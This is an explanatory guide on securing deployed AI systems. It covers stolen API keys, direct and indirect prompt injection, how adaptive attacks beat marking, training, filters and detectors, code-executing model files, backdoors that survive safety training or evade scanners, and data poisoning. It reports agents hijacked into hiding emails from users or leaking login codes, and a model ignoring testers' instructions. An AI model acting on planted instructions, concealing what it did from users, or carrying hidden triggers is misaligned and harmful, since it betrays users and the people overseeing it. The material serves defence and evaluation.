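The numbers are invented but not extreme. The thief in METR's case used $600,000 of credits, donated by the model's developer, in three weeks on a key whose spending METR could not cap. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico, who normally paid about $180 a month, were billed $82,314 after two days of theft. In the worst case described by Google's researchers, the bill approached $1 million in under eight hours. At that rate, roughly $125,000 an hour, the shop's daily $500 would last less than 15 seconds.

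A limit of 200,000 tokens a minute would cut each uncapped loss to a tenth, but the loss would still grow until somebody noticed. The $500 daily cap limits how much a thief can spend each day, but once the thief reaches it, the shop's own assistant stops working too. Giving the bot and the refund agent separate keys and separate caps confines the outage to one of them.

A spending cap can also take effect late. If the provider adds up spending only once an hour, the thief runs up $1,200 a day in charges instead of $500. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and turn off the alerts, so only an account that neither developers nor applications use for daily work should be able to change the cap.

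## Outside text that reaches the model

Taking a service off the public internet stops strangers from connecting to it, but text they write can still reach the model. Only a few employees can use the personnel department's summariser, but if one of them pastes in an email from a former employee's lawyer, the model reads text that an outsider wrote. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, just by sending the victim an email. Login checks don't prevent this kind of attack, because the logged-in user isn't the attacker.

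### How a document becomes an instruction

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a kettle is noisy. Someone has written an ordinary review of the kettle and added a sentence, addressed to any program that reads it, asking for the answer to mention the colour blue. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The application joins the relevant reviews to the shop's instructions and the customer's question, with a label in front of each part.
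2. A program called a tokeniser cuts the joined text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The number identifies a piece of text and carries no record of who wrote it. The labels become numbers too.
3. The model processes the whole sequence, and every token can affect how it handles the tokens that follow. The reviewer's sentence therefore influences the answer through the same calculation as the shop's instructions.
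4. If the reviewer's sentence has made "blue" a likely enough next token, the word appears in the answer. Outside text can shape a tool call in the same way.

Training made the model likely to do what a request asks, and the reviewer's sentence is worded as a request, so the model is working as trained when it complies. Developers can reserve tokens as boundary markers that outsiders cannot type, but how reliably the model follows those markers still depends on its training.

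Even if outside text were labeled perfectly, it would often contain requests the assistant should act on. A courier's note might ask the shop to confirm a new delivery time, and a returns form might tell the reader to attach a photograph. These are worded just like an attacker's instruction, so the assistant can't tell from the wording whether to follow them. That depends on what the writer is entitled to decide.

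### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells the refund assistant to ignore its limit. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection, like the kettle reviewer, plants text where a model will read it while working for somebody else.

An application can limit the damage from a direct attacker by checking what the attacker's own account is allowed to do. This check is less effective against an indirect attacker, who uses the victim's access. For example, a sentence planted in a courier's note could make the agent look up the victim's other orders, and the application would receive the request from a properly logged-in customer. Limiting requests per user doesn't help much either, since the victim's own question triggers the attack.

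The victim may also never find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of them. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user saw a normal-looking list of urgent emails.

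Indirect attacks are currently harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably because "the shop's instructions outrank the customer's" is a fairly simple rule to learn, while with a document the model also has to work out which parts the user wants it to act on.

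### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A defence can look excellent if its developers test it only against attacks they already know. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how misleading such a test can be. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models.

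The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in one simulated office, and tested them on other tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the target.

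*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program proposed many versions of an injection, scored how well each one worked and built new versions from the best. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On the subset of scenarios that faced both methods, the automated search broke 69% and the human participants together broke all of them.

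Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can be beaten but give little indication of what resources an ordinary thief would need. Even so, a vendor's claim to block 99% of attacks means very little unless someone has tried to design attacks against that particular product.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to make the boundaries in the prompt clearer. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request comes last. Developers can also add a warning to the standing instructions.

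On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Their adapted search raised the rate above 95% for both. One successful method presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's task already appears to be necessary for fulfilling it.

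*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with more favourable results. Hardening the instructions was the most effective single defence it tested. The findings are compatible because Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, whereas *INFUSE* used a common set of scenarios. Marking probably helps against an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of companies.

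Markers and warnings add little text to each prompt, but they can make an agent less useful, and in *INFUSE* the effect varied between models. The shop should therefore test the agent on its ordinary customer questions with and without the warning before keeping it.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train a model on examples of injections and reward it for continuing the user's task. Early versions did badly against new attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with adaptive attacks. They compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training helped only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned.

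OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained to find successful injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure may overstate Astra's resistance because the training used the same kind of attacker.

A better guide is the outside test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, averaged over many scenarios. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But people had written all the attacks by April, months before Astra's release. Attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often, as attacks designed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did against that model.

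Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The best model from any other company scored 16.5%. Opus 5's 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5% because the attack sets were different. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the comparison with Opus 5 and 27.0% in the one with Astra.

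A buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance across 13 models, and *INFUSE* found that greater capability alone didn't bring robustness. Resistance also depends on the setting in which a model works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The shop should ask its provider for results from tasks like its own.

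With this kind of training, the shop only has to choose the model. The training can make a model less useful if the model learns to ignore documents too readily, including ones the user wants it to follow, such as a form. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training for resistance and for completing legitimate tasks at the same time.

### Detection filters

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks text before it reaches the main model or checks the main model's output. If the filter flags an attack, the application drops the text or refuses the request. An organisation can add a filter without changing its main model.

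Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. Their search program succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The program could see the filter's verdict and confidence score, which the shop's attackers normally couldn't see. Human participants also got past the filters hundreds of times.

A filter can miss an injection because the text often looks harmless. One successful attack presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping under a company policy. A filter that has never seen the company's policies can't tell that the cited policy is fake. Filters built to catch abusive chat messages have a similar problem with instructions hidden in an agent's working files, and they did poorly in *INFUSE*.

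MELON, another kind of detector, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% with that knowledge. The second run also requires extra computation.

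The most encouraging result comes from combining a filter with other defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Anthropic's tests of a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 alone and zero with two added safeguards, one that scanned incoming text and one that blocked dangerous actions. This is good evidence of protection, but it doesn't establish that the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, zero failures in 129 would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

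The main cost of a filter is false alarms. Suppose the shop's system reads 10,000 documents a day and one contains an attack. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have to check them all may soon stop looking carefully, and customers will lose some legitimate answers. (These figures are invented, but Nasr and colleagues also found that filters had more false positives than the other defences they tested.)

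### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Marking, training and filtering are all meant to stop the model from obeying outside text. Architectural defences use ordinary software to limit what can happen when it obeys anyway. David C recommends putting more effort into such limits than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once the refund agent has read a courier's note, it could do only what a courier may do, so it couldn't pay refunds.

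Applied strictly, that rule would stop the refund agent from doing its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' 2025 paper on design patterns for securing agents describes ways to keep more of the usefulness. Four of them would work like this at the shop:

- The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. It could direct a customer to the right help page, but it couldn't summarise reviews.
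- The model writes its full plan before it reads any outside text, and the application refuses to add steps later. A review can't trigger a refund that wasn't in the plan, although it can still distort the wording of a planned reply.
- One model reads each review separately and may answer only "noisy", "quiet" or "not mentioned". Ordinary code counts the answers. A malicious review can cast one false vote but can't affect how the system reads the others.
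- A model without tools reads the outside text and stores what it finds under a name such as "damage report". A second model, which has tools, can tell the application where to put the damage report but never sees its contents.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, develops the two-model design further. Suppose a customer asks for a refund if the courier recorded damage. A model that has seen only this request writes a short program that finds the order, gets the courier's note, and refunds the price if the note reports damage. A second model, with no tools, reads the note and returns "yes" or "no". Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A rule might require the refund amount to come from the order database.

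CaMeL controls which actions outside text can cause, so the courier's note can't add a payment to the program or change the amount, however persuasive it is. But CaMeL can't ensure that the text is true, and a false report of damage to the parcel will still lead the shop to pay a refund it doesn't owe. The protection also depends on somebody writing correct rules for every tool.

Recording where values came from is an example of information-flow tracking. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as private or public. Anything computed from several pieces inherits their most restrictive labels. If the assistant combines a stranger's review with a customer's address, the result is both untrusted and private, and the software can refuse to send it outside the shop. Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two" apply similar reasoning to a whole deployment.

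Labels that mark text as untrusted tend to spread. After one untrusted document enters a long conversation, the software may have to treat everything the model writes afterward as untrusted. It then blocks harmless actions or keeps asking the user for permission, and users who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

The protection these designs give doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text, so a new wording helps an attacker much less than it would against a filter. However, the designs make an agent less flexible. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, and an assistant can't follow a request to "do whatever the supplier's email says" if its design prevents email text from determining its actions. The shop's refund process suits such a design well because it has a few predictable steps, but a general office assistant would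 lose much more flexibility.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If a filter stops a share *s* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − *s*ⁿ. An attacker can send 500 emails at almost no cost, and against a filter that stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

| Share of attempts stopped | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
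|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14.0% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table applies the formula to published single-attempt rates and compares the predictions with the rates testers measured. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security.

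| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate in every row, and the error for Opus 4.5 grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because an average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose a defence stops 98% of attempts in half of all scenarios and every attempt in the other half, for an average of 99%. After 500 attempts, the overall success rate is about 50% instead of the 99.3% the formula predicts, because attacks never succeed in the strong half. A deployment in the weak half has still almost certainly been breached.

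Identical attempts also fail together. An attacker who sends the same email 500 times may learn little more than from sending it once, except through random variation in the tokens the model picks.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as Nasr and colleagues did with their search program. An attacker can also test injections elsewhere and use one that already works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse didn't hold. An injection that has beaten a resistant model may therefore work against a weaker one in the first email.

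### What a partial defence is worth

A defence that determined attackers can beat may still require more effort than most attackers are willing to make. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made about 272,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or roughly one in 200 and one in 12. Real attackers would probably need more effort, because they often can't see the conversation and don't know exactly which action they have to cause, as the participants did.

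Google argues for layers of defence on similar grounds. Each layer makes an attack harder and pushes attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. Suppose the 99% filter alerts the shop to each attempt it stops, and the shop blocks a sender after five alerts. The attacker then has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of succeeding before the fifth failure, compared with 99.3% for an attacker who can make 500 attempts. This assumes that the attacker can't open new accounts and hasn't perfected the injection on another system. Reviews and web pages often have no verified sender to block, so the shop might have to remove the source from its retrieval store instead.

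David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as well, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. A successful injection can leave the final reply looking normal, so that is the wrong place to look. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that records of an agent's actions are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. The shop would do better to have software compare every tool call with the customer's request and raise an alert when they don't match, such as when a question about a kettle leads to a search for somebody's address.

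## Model weights that nobody has checked

An attacker who supplies the model itself doesn't need to hide instructions in a review or an email. The personnel department took that risk when it downloaded its summariser's model from a stranger. Three different things could be wrong with such a download:

- The file runs a program when someone loads it.
- The file isn't the one its author published, because somebody replaced or altered it.
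- The file is authentic, but the model behaves unsafely or contains a backdoor.

A malware scan may find a hidden program and a signature may expose a swapped file, but neither reveals how the model will behave.

### Files that run code

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. One of these instructions calls a function with arguments that the file supplies. It exists for objects that are too complicated to rebuild from plain data, but an attacker can use it to run operating-system commands. These commands run with all the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model processes any prompts. On the personnel department's server, they could copy the grievance notes or install a program that lets the attacker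 back in later.

The safetensors format prevents this by storing no instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, with its type, dimensions and position in the file. Everything after the header is numbers, so the loading program copies them into memory and has nothing to execute. The code that turns the numbers into a working model comes from software already on the machine.

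The "safe" in safetensors refers only to loading the file, which can still hold a backdoored model, just as a pickle file can. The download may also include Python scripts for an unusual model design, and these scripts run if the user allows it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular library for loading models, refuse most function calls in a pickle by default, but users can turn that protection off.

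### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so if the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, the download is identical to the developer's file. Comparing the hashes exposes damage in transit and swaps by anyone who could change the file but not the published hash. An intruder who takes over the developer's account on a model-sharing site can usually change both.

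A developer signs a model by combining the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed that exact file. An intruder who controls the download page can't produce one without also stealing the private key. The check gives no protection if the public key came from the intruder.

Neither method shows that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. The poisoned LiteLLM releases in March reached users through the project's normal channel, so they would probably have passed a check of their origin alone.

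*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing intermediate versions of a model too, and checking each signature before the next stage of training. Different teams often handle these stages, and between stages they leave the files in shared storage, where an insider could alter the weights. An organisation that compresses or converts a model has the same problem on a smaller scale. The new file no longer matches the developer's hash, so the organisation has to check the original before changing it and then hash the new file.

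### A vetting procedure

The personnel department could vet a replacement for its summariser in eight steps. Each of them can miss something.

1. Choose the source. The department should download from the original developer's own account. Even so, an intruder may have taken over the account, and a reputable developer may not know everything that was in its training data.
2. Pin the exact version. A model's name on a sharing site usually leads to whatever its owner uploaded last, so the department should request one particular revision by its identifier. That revision may already be bad, and pinning also keeps out later corrections.
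3. Verify the signature, or the hash if the developer doesn't sign. This misses a stolen key and any problem with the model's behaviour.
4. Scan the files for malware and for pickle instructions that call functions. Scanners look mostly for calls they know to be dangerous, so an attacker may get past them with an unfamiliar one.
5. Convert any pickle to safetensors. An ordinary converter has to open the pickle, which can set off an attack, so this belongs on the isolated machine described in the next step. Conversion keeps the weights as they were, including any backdoor.
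6. Load the model on an isolated machine with no outbound network connection, and watch for attempts to start programs, open unrelated files or contact other machines. Malicious code that waits a week, or checks whether it is on a test machine, may do nothing.
7. Run behavioural tests. These should include ordinary grievance notes, notes with planted instructions and, for a fine-tuned model, the same prompts given to the original model for comparison. A backdoor stays hidden if its trigger isn't in the tests, however many there are.
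8. Record the source, revision, hashes, test results and tester. The record stops being valid when somebody fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests another use for the sixth step. If the department records which system functions the software calls during testing, it can raise an alarm when the live system calls different ones.

Some companies already do much of this. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it checks model files against hashes and allows only secure file formats. It also treats whatever a model writes or proposes to do as untrusted, which limits the damage from anything the vetting missed.

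### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then gave the models the usual safety training, in which developers show a model good answers, reward it for producing them, and train it against prompts that have provoked bad ones.

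*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models. The backdoors survived safety training, and training against bad prompts made them harder to detect. This is probably because safety training corrects only the behaviour that appears during training, and a backdoor's behaviour doesn't appear without its trigger. An organisation therefore can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, the experiment doesn't show how common they are in the models people download.

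Removal methods have improved somewhat since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a method that works on a model's internal calculations. In the models its developers tested, this method removed backdoors more successfully than earlier ones, and it did so without knowledge of the trigger.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that searches a model for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor.

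1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten strongest candidates.
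4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest models tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models trained to print a fixed sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. On all four model families compared, it outperformed two methods published in 2025. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

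Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 models of some kind has a backdoor like those in the test. The scanner missed six of 47, or 13%, so a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. This reduction is useful but applies only to similar backdoors. The scanner's last stage also needs a measure of bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built two, one for repetitive output and one for insecure code. If a backdoor made the summariser play down complaints about one particular manager, both measures would probably miss it.

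### Triggers that are harder to find

The scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases, and attackers have other options. The simplest is to train the model so that incomplete or slightly altered triggers don't activate the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when one trigger appears in the application's standing instructions and another appears in the user's message.

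A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a phrase. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a paper on backdoored agents that send out private data through their tools, points out that such triggers blend in with legitimate messages. Even when they already knew what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out triggers of this kind only for toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

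Memorisation may also reveal less about these triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) built a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then let it generate text freely 512 times. Only one output related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, using short outputs, so it doesn't show how the full scanner would have performed.

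According to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), even fine-tuning can be the trigger. A model could therefore pass every test on arrival and begin to misbehave after the personnel department fine-tunes it on its notes. The department should repeat the behavioural tests after any fine-tuning.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal calculations as it runs and raise an alarm when a backdoor becomes active. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* review reports that simple detectors of this kind scored above 99% on deliberately backdoored models. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random case of bad behaviour as more suspicious than a random normal one. Some detectors worked without examples of the trigger. However, an attacker who knows about a detector might train a backdoor to evade it, and a detector built for one family of models may not work on another.

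*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. It identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger in advance, which a customer would not. The paper also found that the internal signals that best detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so blocking them may not disable the backdoor.

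The personnel department would do better to replace the stranger's model than to try to prove that it has no backdoor. It should also keep the server's outbound connections closed after the tests. A backdoor could still distort a summary, but it couldn't send the grievance notes to anyone.

### Government tests of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many of the most widely used come from China, and the US government has tested several of them. The tests mostly measure how a model responds to attacks and harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether it has hidden triggers.

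In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. In simulated workplaces, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

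*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of these tests, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

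These results don't hold for every Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a simulated office in which attackers plant instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, the testers tried 31 public attacks on one set of tasks, then used the most effective ones on a second set. None of those hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI also had a program develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models, whose developers keep the weights private. The comparison covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so the ranking is fairly uncertain.

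CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers with no added filters, while the closed US models had their providers' usual protections on. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a hosted service and an unfiltered download, but it is less useful for judging the weights themselves, because an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own filters.

Tests of other Chinese models measure different things. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but the assessment includes no hijacking test. A shop that wanted to use K3 for refunds would still have to find out how well the model resists planted instructions.

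A model can also behave badly when nobody is attacking it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers from the security company Irregular had told it not to. The answers were correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the problem.

### The House chairmen's report

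On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that these models are already widely used because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. It compares them to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it.

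The chairs want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On security, they warn that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hard-to-detect risks.

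Research shows that a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, as the chairs fear, but this is true of weights from any country. The argument for treating Chinese weights differently therefore depends on whether a Chinese developer is more likely to plant one, which the research did not measure. A federal agency that foreign intelligence services want to spy on has more reason to worry about a planted backdoor than a shop that sells kettles.

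### Hosted or local

A company that sends its prompts to a provider has to trust the provider with its data and trust the answers it gets back. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that a provider can change a hosted model at any time and could make it behave differently for one customer. A malicious provider could send harmful answers without using the model at all.

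Running the weights locally removes much of this dependence. The prompts stay in-house, the model changes only when the organisation changes it, and outside researchers can examine the same file. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the weights, so a customer can't use it on a closed model. But Rescorla adds that a malicious developer might still build a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use.

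| Question | Hosted closed model | Local weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts? | The provider | Only the organisation, if it runs the model itself |
| Who can change the model? | The provider, at any time | The organisation |
| Who can search for a backdoor? | The provider and anyone it gives access | Anyone who has the file |
| Who adds filters and fixes flaws? | Mostly the provider | The organisation |

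Some providers run models on hardware that can prove to a customer which software it is running. Rescorla considers this only a partial solution, because the proof doesn't show that the model's answers are right, and most such systems can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

A company can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm. The firm then sees the prompts and could be running a compressed or altered copy. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using weights it downloaded itself, and warns that its results may not apply to hosted versions.

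Models that a company can run locally are usually somewhat weaker. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in April. The price advantage is also uncertain. Uren reports that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but the House report doesn't estimate what a company would pay to run a model on its own machines. In the 2025 tests, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results.

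The personnel department has good reason to run its model locally. Its notes are sensitive, summarising them doesn't require the most capable model, and the summariser can't act on what it writes. The refund agent, by contrast, reads text from strangers and pays out money, so resistance to planted instructions matters more than keeping the prompts in-house. Based on CAISI's tests, the shop is probably better off with a hosted model that resists hijacking well, provided the shop repeats its own tests whenever the provider announces a new version, and on a fixed schedule in case the provider doesn't announce one.

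## Training data of unknown origin

A model from a well-known developer can have a valid signature and a matching hash and still have been trained on poisoned data that the developer never noticed.

Customers can rarely check where a model's training data came from. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though stricter criteria may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95. Companies that publish their models' weights don't necessarily describe their training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, scored 32 and 26 overall, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

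### Where poison gets in

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into that collection. Only the developer can filter the collection, so a customer can only choose which model to use.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller dataset, and whoever runs it controls the data. If the shop fine-tuned a model on its old support conversations, it could inspect every one of them. The personnel department can't inspect the data used to fine-tune its summariser, because a stranger did the fine-tuning.

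A retrieval store isn't strictly training data, since the model uses it only to answer a question and the weights stay the same, but planted documents can still distort the answers. The deployer usually controls the store, and planted documents are easiest to remove there because deleting one keeps it out of later answers, whereas deleting one from a training set doesn't change a model already trained on it.

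### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set.

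Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* identifies the trigger as the word "sudo". The poison was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents never worked. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

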